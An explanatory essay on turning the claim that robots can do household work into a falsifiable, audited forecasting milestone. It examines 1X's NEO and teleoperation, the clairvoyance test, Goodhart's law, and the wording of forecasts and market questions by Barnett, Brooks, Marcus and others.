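# Turning "robots can do household work" into an audited, falsifiable milestone

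## What the claim leaves open and why a threshold can be tested

"Robots can do household work" is a claim about Physical AI (also called embodied AI), which is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot body. Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers have been in homes for years, and since late 2025 people have been able to order a humanoid robot that its maker advertises for laundry, dishes and tidying. Forecasters, investors and potential buyers want to know when such machines will do the work well enough to matter. The claim is too vague to help them because it doesn't specify a chore, a home, a success rate, a limit on human help or a price. They need a milestone, meaning a stated event with a date and a test, so that a forecast of it can turn out true or false.

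### One robot, two answers

NEO, from the Californian company 1X, was the humanoid that people could order, at $20,000 or $499 a month. We could ask two people who follow robotics closely whether NEO can do household work.

Evidence about one robot, 1X's NEO, can be used both to support and to dispute the claim that robots can do household work. 1X offers NEO for folding laundry, unloading the dishwasher and watering plants, and SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* says it ships with the ability to do a number of common chores. The same article reports that The Wall Street Journal spent a day with NEO in October 2025 and did not see it complete one task on its own, because a person in a virtual-reality headset was controlling it throughout. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives opening a door as an example of what NEO can do alone, and estimates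 that anything longer than 30 seconds is probably too much for it. 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, promised that NEO would do most tasks autonomously during 2026, though the quality would not be great at first. A later Czech article, SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, reports that NEO still does only basic chores alone, and that 1X staff guide it through unfamiliar ones by headset.

The two people are using the words differently, so neither needs to have a fact wrong. The articles do differ about how much NEO does alone, which is a symptom of the same problem.

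"Robots can do household work" could mean that a robot did a task once on camera or that it does the task every week for three years. According to a late-2026 article in the Hindustan Times, building a robot that does a task once is much easier than building one that does it hundreds of times a day for years, and a greasy kitchen makes it harder still. The claim also leaves open what counts as having done the task. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) separates four easily confused questions: whether the robot accepted the request, whether its movement finished, whether the physical effect holds, and whether the user got what they wanted. In its example, a grasping routine reports success while the cup is still on the shelf.

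The word "robots" is just as loosely defined. BGR argues that a remotely controlled machine contradicts the definition of a robot and is closer to a high-tech puppet. Similarly, the programmer John Carmack says in TecnoAndroid's *Neo, il robot domestico, ecco cosa fa davvero* that he would call machines like NEO remotely guided domestic services until they become independent. But nobody disputes that a robot vacuum cleaner is a robot, and if that is enough, "robots can do household work" became true long ago.

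"Household work" covers jobs that vary widely in difficulty. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) looked at six chores in February 2026. They judged folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom "validated in lab". Watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash had "significant limits in lab", and cooking simple meals was at the "early research stage".

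Citing numbers does not settle the argument either, if each side cites different ones. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, takes the headline figure from Stanford's AI Index. Rivière and Denain cite a 95% success rate that the developer Physical Intelligence reports for folding T-shirts and shorts. These figures could both be accurate if robots fold T-shirts well but fail at most other household tasks.

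### Who is driving, and what kind of evidence it is

Rivière and Denain call a robot autonomous if it can perceive its environment, make decisions and act without human control. The Journal saw the opposite extreme, teleoperation, in which a remote person directly controls the robot's movements. A supervised robot runs itself while a person watches and can step in. Some firms already have workers in low-wage countries oversee small fleets of delivery vehicles this way, according to the Hindustan Times article. The useful unit to count is the human intervention, meaning any action by a person, remote or on site, that the robot needed to continue or finish safely. Taking over the gripper for four seconds because the robot is stuck counts as an intervention, but watching does not.

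These labels fit a particular job on a particular day better than they fit a model of robot. In its announcement of the factory humanoid AIR, the Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) says that a human operator controls the robot at the start of every job. The robot learns from the recordings until it can do the task itself, typically within a month, and the operator then stays on hand for anything new. Whether AIR is autonomous therefore has no stable answer, but an auditor can count the interventions it needed on a given run, such as its 400th. This is the company's own account of a factory product, though 1X's headset sessions follow much the same plan in the home.

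The evidence also varies in strength. In a demonstration, the maker picks the task, the room and the footage, so viewers can conclude only that the robot succeeded at least once. In a trial, someone fixes the tasks and the number of attempts beforehand, then reports every attempt, including failures. In a paid service, customers book the job, pay for it and can complain about the result.

Payment doesn't seem to belong at the top of this scale. Tau Robotics charges San Franciscans $60 an hour for cleaning by a humanoid that it brings to their homes, but an outsider can't tell from the fee alone who moved the arms or whether the fee covers the cost. A company may also want the training data more than the money. Tau's rival Asimov, for example, gives away a first three-hour clean by a human cleaner covered in sensors. The Hindustan Times article cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint,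 which found that over three-fifths of the robots shipped between January and June 2026 went to entertainers, researchers or projects that gather data.

Engineers have long used staged scales to describe how mature a technology is. NASA's technology readiness levels run from a laboratory demonstration to use on a mission, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks credits them with changing how people think about technology, in a discussion that Tetlock (2015) led in *Edge Master Class 2015*. Rivière and Denain's five categories form a similar scale for robots, from early research to production deployment. But the definition of a stage can still contain vague words. Their "validated in lab" stage requires most of the necessary capabilities with "reasonable reliability", and our two people could still disagree about what "reasonable" means.

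### A claim that can lose

The philosopher Karl Popper called a claim falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Bare existence claims, he noted, fail this test. No number of black ravens can contradict "There is a white raven somewhere", since the next one might be white. Read literally, "robots can do household work" is also an existence claim. One video of a robot folding a towel would confirm it, and no number of failed attempts would refute it.

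People who deny the claim can also avoid being proven wrong, but in a different way. A single folded towel would refute the literal statement that robots cannot do household work, so they tend to say that robots cannot *really* do it, and then discount each new success as not real household work.

Now put in a threshold: "In 100 booked kitchen cleanings during 2027, customers will accept at least 90 after the first visit, with no human intervention." Eleven failures refute that. There is nothing special about 90, and someone with a different purpose might want 70 or 99. What matters is that both sides can see before the test which results would count against them. (A claim about the robot's underlying success rate is a bit softer than a claim about the count in one test. A robot with a true rate of 95% can have a terrible week, so the tester has to say in advance how much bad luck to allow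 for, and that depends on the number of visits.)

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a test designer whose forecast proved wrong. He chose tasks, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, that he expected to be out of reach for robots with simple grippers and no sense of touch. Robots of that kind did them within months, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what such machines could do. If he had predicted only that robots would keep struggling with fiddly jobs, these results would not have forced him to change his mind.

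### The clairvoyance test

A forecast question needs more than falsifiability, because two people can interpret it differently even if each interpretation is falsifiable. Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, have a check for this ambiguity. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes it for interviewers who turn experts' judgements into probabilities. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein had presented the paper in November 1972, and Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted it in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*.

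The check is whether a clairvoyant could state the value of the uncertain quantity without asking for clarification. Their example is the price of wheat in 1974. Even a clairvoyant who knows every price anyone ever paid would have to ask how much wheat, of what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether buying or selling. She could answer if asked for the closing price of durum wheat on a named day at a named exchange. Staël von Holstein and Matheson (1978) define the "Clairvoyance Test" in nearly the same terms in the glossary of *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, as a matter of specifying a single number.

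Forecasters now apply it to yes-or-no questions too. *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a guidance page from the Unjournal, which organises evaluations of research, gives "Will the US decline as a world power?" as an example of a question that does not easily pass. A better-formed question on the same theme is whether the US will lose first place in the IMF's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

The clairvoyant knows everything about the world, so if she still needs to ask something, the question writer has left it unclear. To answer "Will a robot be able to clean a kitchen by the end of 2027?", she would need to ask whether a kitchen counts if the robot has practised there for a month, whether somebody in another city may take over to handle the oven door, whether the dishes must be in the machine or wiping the counters is enough, and whether one success is sufficient. The answers belong in the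 resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a forecast question resolves yes or no. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a similar example from driverless cars. In "Will Waymo expand to London?", "expand" could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those arrive months apart.

Spetzler and Staël von Holstein also note that people's estimates depend on assumptions they never state, such as no war and no major strike. When the outcome falls outside their range, they are less surprised than they should be, because they never felt responsible for taking such events into account. A vague milestone lets someone forecasting robot progress excuse a miss in the same way, for example by saying 80% while privately assuming that remote help is allowed.

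Setting a testable threshold makes a track record possible. Tetlock, a psychologist whose Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, explains that when a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the things they call 70% likely should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts that each ended in a definite yes or no, since one failed 70% prediction doesn't show poor calibration. Scoring rules can then summarize the whole record as a number.

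The test relies on a clairvoyant who sees everything, but the person who has to resolve the question has limited information. "No human intervention" passes the test easily once the term is defined, because in each visit somebody either intervened or didn't. But if only the robot's maker has the operating logs, outsiders can't check the claim. A public milestone therefore also needs an audit by a party independent of the maker, with access to the full list of visits and the logs.

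### Precise about the wrong thing

The milestone "a robot folds 800 napkins in 24 hours without human help" is precise enough that anyone who knew the facts could tell whether it had been met. Rivière and Denain report that a model from DYNA Robotics has already met it, folding more than 850 napkins in a day with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. That result has had almost no effect on housework in people's homes.

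Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Policymakers care about the stability of the Eurozone, but tournament questions can only cover things like Spanish bond yields. Critics compare this to a drunkard looking for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists ways a technical question can fail to capture the uncertainty its writer had in mind, including ambiguity, "spurious resolutions" and "trivial pathways". The napkins look like a trivial pathway.

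Tetlock suggests asking a cluster of questions that each bear modestly on the main one. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend choosing questions whose answers correlate strongly with the outcome people care about and weakly with each other. By that rule, a household robot's success rate is better paired with the price of a visit than with a second success rate on slightly different towels.

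Another way to choose is to ask people what would change their minds. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI specialists and three highly skilled generalist forecasters about AI risk, and used the interviews to produce 75 questions whose answers would shift their views significantly. The same method would work for our two people. If success with napkins wouldn't change the sceptic's mind but success in fifty strangers' kitchens would, the question about kitchens is better.

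The political scientist Margaret Levi pressed Tetlock on whether the answers to a cluster of small questions really add up to an answer to the big one. Several aggressive acts by China might each have a local cause and imply nothing about a larger decision. Tetlock agreed that they need not imply it, and claimed only that they shift the probabilities. That is a real concession, but it probably matters less for household work than for geopolitics, because a government's intentions are hidden, while anyone can check whether a kitchen is clean and read the bill. The indicators for household work are mostly parts of the outcome itself.

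The claim will still leave out some of what people care about, such as whether they would trust a machine with cameras in the bedroom. For such questions, Tetlock mentions a proposal by Drazen Prelec of MIT to have forecasters predict what an expert panel will conclude on a set date. Karger and colleagues build on the general idea of forecasting other people's judgements, but caution that such measures are imperfect proxies for objective ones.

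The 1972 paper's first requirement, listed ahead of clarity, is that the quantity should be important to the decision, so the clairvoyant test was never meant to be used alone. Somebody deciding whether to buy a robot, or whether to train as a cleaner, can say which success rate and which price would change the decision, and those figures make much better thresholds than round numbers.

### When the number becomes the target

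In the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed in his writing on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* uses AI developers' term "benchmaxxing" for the extreme case, in which developers put high scores first even while their models lag at the abilities the benchmark is meant to measure.

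Benchmark gaming came late to robotics because few of its benchmarks were worth gaming. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* suggests that this has changed. Its example is RoboArena, where volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs. Some teams that volunteered as evaluators often left part of their assigned evaluations undone, which could in principle let them influence which results get counted.

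A maker can reach a target completion rate without improving the robot. It can take bookings only from small, tidy flats, ask customers to clear the floor first, run the test in homes where the robot has already practised, or hire more remote operators.

Measuring several things at once makes the milestone harder to game, but not impossible, when a trick that improves one number makes another worse. Extra operators raise completions, but they also raise the intervention count and the cost of a visit. Choosing easy homes raises the success rate, but a published list of declined bookings would expose it. A subsidised price is harder to catch because it harms only the investors' finances.

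Hidden test homes guard against a different trick, training the robot on the test. A home is unseen if no data from it were used to train or tune the robot, or to map the home for it, before the test. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* similarly argues for crowdsourced tests, because fresh requests help prevent the overfitting that was a perennial problem in computer vision. The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar rooms can be small. Rivière and Denain describe a Physical Intelligence tidying model, trained on data from about 104 homes, that performed nearly as well as a version trained in the test environments.

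Every new round of testing needs new homes, because the robot's cameras record each home during the visit and it is no longer unseen. Hidden homes also do not prevent a remote operator from controlling the robot successfully, because a person can work well in a home they have never seen.

Concern about Goodhart's law can also go too far. If the measure is jobs accepted by customers, in ordinary homes that the maker did not choose, a company that tries to raise it is mostly improving its product. The problem is worst when the measure is far from the goal, which is one more reason not to use napkin tasks as the measure.

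### What a narrow pass is worth

The robots' success on the key and peanut butter tasks is also a warning. Scientific American's headline describes them as beating the test, but Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's reliability across these tasks averaged around 52%. They also report that the company used under nine hours of task-specific data for most of them and did not show that the skills transferred to other locks or doors. The test's designer thought the tasks would require a sense of force, but the robots managed them with cameras and more video demonstrations, so the pass did not demonstrate the ability he wanted to test.

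Rivière and Denain's rule for such cases is that nobody should assume transfer unless a test explicitly shows it. Grid Robotics uses breakfast at home to show how far apart four levels of ability are, in which a robot executes a single action, completes a task, coordinates a workflow or fulfils a standing role. Passing at one level is weak evidence about the next. Similarly, failures on a bad day at 1X's headquarters in October 2025 cannot settle what household robots in general can do.

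The result should be stated with its conditions: which robot and software were used, which chores were finished, in what kind of homes, how often, and with how much help. Headlines tend to drop such qualifiers, but they are more likely to be repeated if they are part of the milestone's name, as in "first-visit kitchen cleaning in unseen flats". The date should be included too, because even a fair result from February may be a poor guide to what robots can do in December. Grid Robotics reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models with suitable software around them matched or beat specialised robot programs on many benchmarks.

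## How forecasters have worded household robot milestones

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, has written one of the most detailed public questions about household robots, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*. It is on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events and the price of a Yes share serves as the crowd's probability. The answer is Yes if, before 1 January 2030, anyone in the world develops a robot that meets about a dozen requirements and credible public evidence documents it. On 16 December 2025, after about 640 people had traded, the price was 49%.

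Two honest judges with the same complete file on one robot would agree on whether it satisfies some of Barnett's clauses and disagree on others.

### Five chores out of six

Barnett requires the robot to be proficient in at least five of six groups of chores: cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, looking after indoor plants and basic pet care. A robot that cleans, does the laundry, washes the dishes and waters the plants perfectly still fails if it can neither cook nor care for pets, even though plenty of people would pay for it. A robot that can't fold a shirt passes if it is proficient in the five groups other than laundry.

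The judges would disagree about what counts as doing a group. Barnett asks for "complete chores", and his laundry group runs "including sorting, washing, drying, folding, ironing, and putting away clothes". For cleaning, he introduces vacuuming, mopping and the rest with "such as". So ironing may be compulsory while mopping is optional, or both lists may be illustrations. Traders had this argument in October 2025, when the company Figure released promotional video of its Figure 03 humanoid. One wrote that the robot now had almost all the skills on the list, and another asked who would trust it with an iron. A trader who thought the robot very close to passing conceded that ironing was missing. (Others pointed out that the company could have tuned the robot to the scene and filmed several takes.)

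The clause on getting around homes has a similar problem. The robot must cope with "a variety of residential environments", including doorways, hallways, "multi-level spaces", different floors, furniture, pets and fragile objects. "A variety" could mean two homes or fifty. A wheeled robot that its owner carries upstairs has arguably not manoeuvred through a multi-level space, but a judge could accept one that rolls down a ramp into a sunken living room. Barnett could have prevented most arguments about multi-level spaces by writing "climbs an ordinary staircase" instead.

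Barnett also wants the robot to adapt to its users by learning household routines, following specific instructions and responding to verbal and non-verbal cues. These requirements have no thresholds, so a lenient judge could pass a robot on non-verbal cues because it stops when someone holds up a hand, while a strict judge could fail every robot.

### Five per cent failures, five times as long

Two judges would probably find it easiest to agree about time. The robot may take up to 500% of the average human time, so if people need six minutes to unload a dishwasher, it gets half an hour. The judges need a stopwatch and an agreed human average, which Barnett doesn't supply but somebody could measure. The limit is also sensible because Epoch AI says robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than humans, so it would admit some current machines and exclude others. Epoch AI adds that a household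 robot working while its owner is out could be five times slower and still be as useful.

The same clause requires results at least as good as most people achieve. This requirement is much harder to apply, because nobody has measured how well most people dust.

Barnett allows a robot to fail at most 5% of the time on average "when given full instructions". He counts as a failure any error that a human would have to fix for the chore to reach a minimum level of satisfaction. This definition rightly excludes errors the robot fixes itself, such as dropping a sock and picking it up again. But because the cap applies to the average, a robot can meet it while doing one chore badly. A robot that fails 1% of the time at four chores and 21% of the time at the fifth averages exactly 5%. Barnett also sets no minimum number of attempts, so one failure in 20 would meet the cap as well as 50 in 1,000,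 though the longer record is far better evidence.

A robot could also meet this definition with human help. If a remote operator steers the gripper around a wine glass, the operator has prevented an error, so there is nothing to fix and perhaps no failure to count. The word "autonomously" appears in the clause about navigating and operating in homes. A strict judge would apply it to every chore, and Barnett very likely meant it that way, but the failure clause doesn't make this clear.

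At a 5% failure rate, a robot given five chores a day has a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of completing them all, assuming failures are independent. At least one chore would fail on nearly one day in four. The only limit on accidents is a "low rate", with no figure given, so a smashed plate in an otherwise finished load might or might not count. The robot must also be able to recognise fire and electrical risks, but house fires are rare, so a few weeks without incident in a few homes can't show that it can.

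### Developed, sold or affordable

Barnett's evidence clause requires "independent reviews, testimonials, or high-quality case studies" from real homes, and high user satisfaction. The "or" weakens the clause a lot because, read literally, it makes testimonials enough, and a maker could collect those from its happiest customers. A judge who reads "independent" as applying to all three kinds of evidence would require much more.

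Traders have also disputed whether the robot must be on sale. One proposed a price limit equal to the cost of hiring humans for five years. Others replied that the rules contain no price limit, and that a question's author should clarify its criteria but not change them once people have bet. Another trader argued that a robot can't have satisfied users unless people can buy or lease it. The reply was that users need only be people other than the developer, who might rent the robot or belong to a select clientele. Under that reading, a robot that costs a million dollars to run could satisfy Barnett's rules. One trader expected a similarly expensive robot, a single working machine in a lab, with spare parts that cost $100,000 each.

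The price on Manifold fell from 67% in January 2025 to 52% in July. It was 53% on 24 November, about a month after 1X opened orders for NEO, so the most publicised home robot launch of the year had little visible effect on the price. When a trader asked why it had not risen, someone replied that timelines had lengthened in general. The 49% figure dates from December 2025, so it does not reflect anything robots did in 2026.

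A price near 50% is quite high for a question with so many conditions. Twelve independent requirements with a 90% chance each would have a 28% chance of all being met. The actual requirements are correlated, since a robot that can cook can probably manage a hallway, and this raises the joint chance. Some traders probably also expect Barnett to overlook a small omission, such as a missing iron.

### A price tag, a sales figure and a diaper

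Shorter questions avoid many of these disputes by measuring something narrower. Several are on Metaculus, a forecasting site that combines its members' probability estimates without any betting. *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* is about a robot that can learn new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. Anyone can check a list price, but it doesn't measure whether the robot can finish a chore. The cutoff is arbitrary enough to exclude NEO, which costs exactly $20,000. The terms "general-purpose" and "capable of learning" are open to the same arguments as Barnett's chores.

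Metaculus's forecast for this question rose from 41.9% in October 2025, with 70 forecasters, to 74% by 21 July 2026, with 112. Part of the rise may come from the newcomers. One reason the page lists for a higher likelihood is "Resolution criteria uncertainties", and another is that many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than the threshold. Some of the 74% therefore likely reflects an expectation that whoever resolves the question will interpret "general-purpose" loosely.

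The Metaculus question *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) measures adoption by counting humanoids sold for domestic tasks before 2031. In October 2025 its 23 forecasters expected 3.47 million. Published sales figures are fairly objective, but the count can include robots that disappoint their buyers and robots steered by remote workers. It is unclear whether a $499-a-month subscription counts as a sale. The question is also scheduled to resolve on 31 December 2029, a year before the sales period ends.

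Even so, a number like this is useful for checking bolder claims. Rodney Brooks, co-founder of the robot vacuum maker iRobot, mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who expects humanoids to be in 10% of US households by 2030. That would be roughly 13 million homes, nearly four times what the Metaculus forecasters expected for the whole world.

Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024) covers a single task, changing a baby's diaper "reliably and safely" without assistance. Two judges might disagree about "reliably", because the question sets no numerical threshold, though they would agree about whether a diaper is on. The robot must also be on sale to the public, so a company's fear of lawsuits could delay a Yes for years after the robots are good enough. In October 2024, the median of 17 forecasters was June 2040, with the middle half of the distribution running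 from 2033 to 2060. By November 2025, the median had moved to July 2041, so the expected wait had not shortened, although with 18 forecasters one or two people can shift a median that far.

Manifold's *Robot Childcare by end of 2030?* has a more extreme version of the liability problem, since it requires the robot to have approval from every relevant state and federal regulator in California. As one trader remarked, this makes the question more about politics than about what robots can do.

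Metaculus also has a question with almost the same title as Barnett's, on when a reliable and general household robot will be developed. In November 2025 its 53 forecasters gave a median of August 2032, with the middle half running from April 2029 to June 2038. If the probability between April 2029 and the median is spread evenly, the chance of development before 2030 is about 30%. Manifold's traders gave 53% in the same month. The crowds differ, and the detailed rules may too, but a gap of more than 20 points between two questions with nearly the same title is a good reason to quote either number only with its question's wording.

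### No human in the loop

Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* is the only one of these questions that has already produced a ruling on a real product. It requires a humanoid that private households can buy at an advertised price and that performs at least five of fifteen listed tasks "out of the box". Someone with no technical background must be able to set it up. The robot must use tools made for humans and work with no human "in the loop" (for example, no remote control).

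When NEO went on pre-order, a trader suggested that it met the market's criteria. Within days, on 29 October 2025, the market's creator ruled on Manifold that it did not qualify because it was mostly remote controlled. The market's autonomy clause allows no human in the loop, but the ruling leaves unclear whether a small amount of remote control would disqualify a robot. One that needs remote help once in fifty jobs fails the clause as written, but the creator might still accept it.

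The task list is weaker. It lets a company choose any five of fifteen tasks, which range from brewing tea to changing a toddler's diaper. That allows 3,003 combinations, compared with six for choosing five of Barnett's six groups. A company could pick tea, used dishes, vacuuming, windows and feeding the animals, and its robot would never have to iron a shirt or cook. The list also sets no success rate. The market has only about 15 traders, so its September 2025 odds (16% for 1X, 12% for Figure and 8% for Tesla, with "Other" ahead at 29%) deserve little weight.

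The meaning of "humanoid" may also change. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, a yearly review of his own forecasts, Brooks (2026) expects companies to replace legs with wheels and hands with grippers but still call the robots humanoids. If he is right, both this market and the sales question could resolve based on machines that their writers would not have called humanoids.

### Demonstration, expensive product, affordable product

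Brooks made his original forecasts on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. One is about a robot that can get around "just about any US home", with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He predicted a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable product no earlier than 2035. Separating these stages is an improvement on "developed", because it prevents a forecaster from claiming credit for a product when there is only a video. The forecast covers only moving around, so a robot could meet it without doing any housework.

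In January 2026 Brooks reported that no laboratory demonstration had happened. He credited Amazon's Astro and Matic's robot vacuum with impressive navigation, but neither can manage a step. That limitation weighed heavily in his verdict. A judge who cared more about clutter than stairs might have been more generous, because Physical Intelligence's tidying robot had already worked in unfamiliar homes.

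By the middle of the year, Brooks (2026) had still seen no demonstration, so he described the 2030 and 2035 dates as "in real danger" in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. But by his own definition, "no earlier than 2030" means that the product will not arrive before 2030, so every delay makes the forecast safer. He presumably means that the robots will come later than he had in mind, but a late arrival can't make this kind of forecast wrong. His forecast for the affordable robot would be correct even if nobody ever built one. For dexterous robot hands he gave two dates, no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, so that forecast would be wrong if the hands arrived before 2030 or had not arrived by 2040.

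Brooks's price terms are vague too, and people could reasonably call NEO either expensive or affordable. NEO also didn't follow his order of stages, since 1X was taking money for a home robot before Brooks had seen a demonstration he would accept. A product can come before the demonstration because remote workers can supply the ability the robot lacks. Brooks has a category, "hemming and hawing", for technology that appears to have arrived but depends on humans in the background. His main example is the driverless taxi company Waymo, which has staff to advise its cars remotely and pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. The category lets Brooks describe such cases honestly, but a forecast question must resolve to Yes or No.

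He has already scored another home forecast, that no robot would physically help elderly people with several tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. He marked it correct in mid-2026, eighteen months early, because he had seen no solid demonstration of even one such task. The forecast is probably right, but he did not need to score it before the deadline.

Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* has only two stages, demo and widespread release. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic of current AI, predicts that in 2029 home humanoids over five feet tall "will still be demos, not in widespread release". Traders gave this a 30% chance in February 2026. It is quite likely that a few thousand customers will be paying for partly remote-controlled robots by then, which would be neither a demo nor a widespread release.

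### Folding like a shop assistant

The laundry item in the AI Impacts expert surveys has the longest record of these forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and its collaborators surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that one milestone was to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". Thirty respondents considered it, and their aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 5.6 years, or by around the start of 2022.

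That date passed without a ruling, because a survey has nobody assigned to judge whether a milestone has been met. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had hoped that milestones due within a decade would show how reliable individual experts are. This milestone could have done that, since it sets a human standard for both quality and speed, but somebody would have had to time the shop assistants, choose the clothes and decide how many items to fold.

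On speed, the robots seem to have missed the date by years. The DYNA Robotics run of more than 850 napkins in 24 hours works out at about one napkin every 100 seconds, while a shop assistant needs a few seconds. But slow robots don't refute the forecast, because the researchers were estimating when the task would become feasible. For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines "feasible" as meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe what a lab could have done if it had tried, so two judges with complete records of every robot in the world might still disagree about whether the milestone had been met.

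Later surveys kept asking about laundry folding. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated almost all the 2016 questions. In an October 2023 survey with around 250 estimates per task, researchers still gave laundry folding at least even odds within ten years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues found no statistically clear change in the laundry forecast between 2022 and 2023. A separate 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), adds very little. In one of its samples, only three people estimated when laundry folding would reach even odds, and they answered 2, 5 and 10 years.

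These medians also depend on how researchers word the question. In 2023, half the respondents named the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given year. The two questions are logically equivalent, but for machines outperforming humans at every task, respondents put even odds 17 years away when asked the first and 34 years away when asked the second. The gap was even larger between tasks and jobs, with respondents expecting machines to do every *task* better and more cheaply by 2047 but not to be able to take over every *occupation* until 2116. Researchers who ask about chores may therefore get much earlier dates than those who ask about replacing cleaners, even if the work is the same.

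Household questions could borrow a clause from a survey item about installing the electrical wiring in a new home. The machine gets a one-sentence description of the task and the information a human would get, with no further human input. This is stricter than Barnett's "full instructions", which could be forty pages long. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that a machine could do the wiring within 17 years.

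Expert panels have given home robots less attention lately. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) presents the panel's June 2026 results, whose headline topics are AI's overall impact on society, the arrival of human-level AI and a benchmark of long software tasks. Forecasting platforms are more useful for 2026 forecasts closer to housework, though anyone can join them.

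### A cook in any kitchen

In 2022 Elon Musk predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as flexible and reliable as a person, by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI managed at least three of them. The third was to work "as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen". This extends a test by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa and others raised the stake to $500,000, and Wadhwa (2022) gives the wording of the kitchen condition as "any old random kitchen".

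Musk had not replied a week later, and the offer led to no bet with him, so the cook item has no odds and nobody to resolve it. Its strength is "arbitrary". The maker can't rehearse in a kitchen that it doesn't know about, and Barnett's "variety" of homes offers no such protection. "Competent" is as loose as anything in Barnett's rules, and the item contains no menu, time limit or number of kitchens. It could also drop out of the result entirely, because AI could win the bet on films, novels and computer code. (In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must manage all three, since three separate systems would not be general.)

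A reader of Marcus's newsletter raised a different objection, that AGI might exist by 2029 and still fail in the kitchen because nobody had built good enough hands. A similar concern later shaped the bet Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on whether AI will manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They explain in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* that they left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly so that the bet would not depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

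That objection makes sense for a bet about intelligence, but it doesn't apply to a milestone about housework, because the householder is left with an unwashed pan whether the robot's software or its gripper failed.

The same bet shows how to fix a vague task. One task was to convert "arbitrary" mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two men limited the kinds of proof and defined success as converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas. A similar revision of the cooking task could specify 20 kitchens and a set menu.

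### Who decides the doubtful cases

Barnett reserves the right to use his discretion, "possibly in consultation with experts". Marcus and Brundage give broad discretion to a panel they both accept, and the judges may take months. Brooks scores his own predictions. The creator of the market on Marcus's 2029 predictions promises to go by "general consensus" and doesn't bet in that market. He admits that fuzzy criteria are bad, but accepts them for the sake of getting the right answer when only internet points are at stake.

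Discretion lets a judge reject a robot that passes on a technicality, such as one that folds only napkins, and no question writer can foresee every technicality. But it also means that traders on Barnett's question are partly forecasting how Barnett will judge. Brooks scores his own predictions, which gives him an interest in the result, though he has at least once loosened a definition to his own disadvantage. His 2018 forecast about taxis in fifty US cities meant cars with no human help. He now also counts services with remote operators, which makes the forecast easier to prove wrong.

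Early rulings on test cases would remove much of the uncertainty but keep the discretion. Since the NEO decision, for example, traders have known that remote control disqualifies a robot. Barnett could announce now whether ironing is compulsory, whether a remote operator's help counts as a failure, and whether a ramp counts as a level.

None of these questions tests in one go whether the robot finishes alone, whether the customer accepts the job after the first visit, how often people step in and whether the visit costs less than a human cleaner. The surveys come nearest, with "unaided" machines that work "better and more cheaply" than people, but that definition applies to every task in the economy. A forecaster who wants the combination for housework has to build it from parts like these:

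| Clause | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett: five of six chore groups | Easy to count, and the robot can skip only one group | Unclear whether each group includes every chore in its list |
| Barnett: at most 5% failures that need a human fix | Gives a number and forgives errors that the robot corrects | No minimum number of attempts, and preventive remote help may not count |
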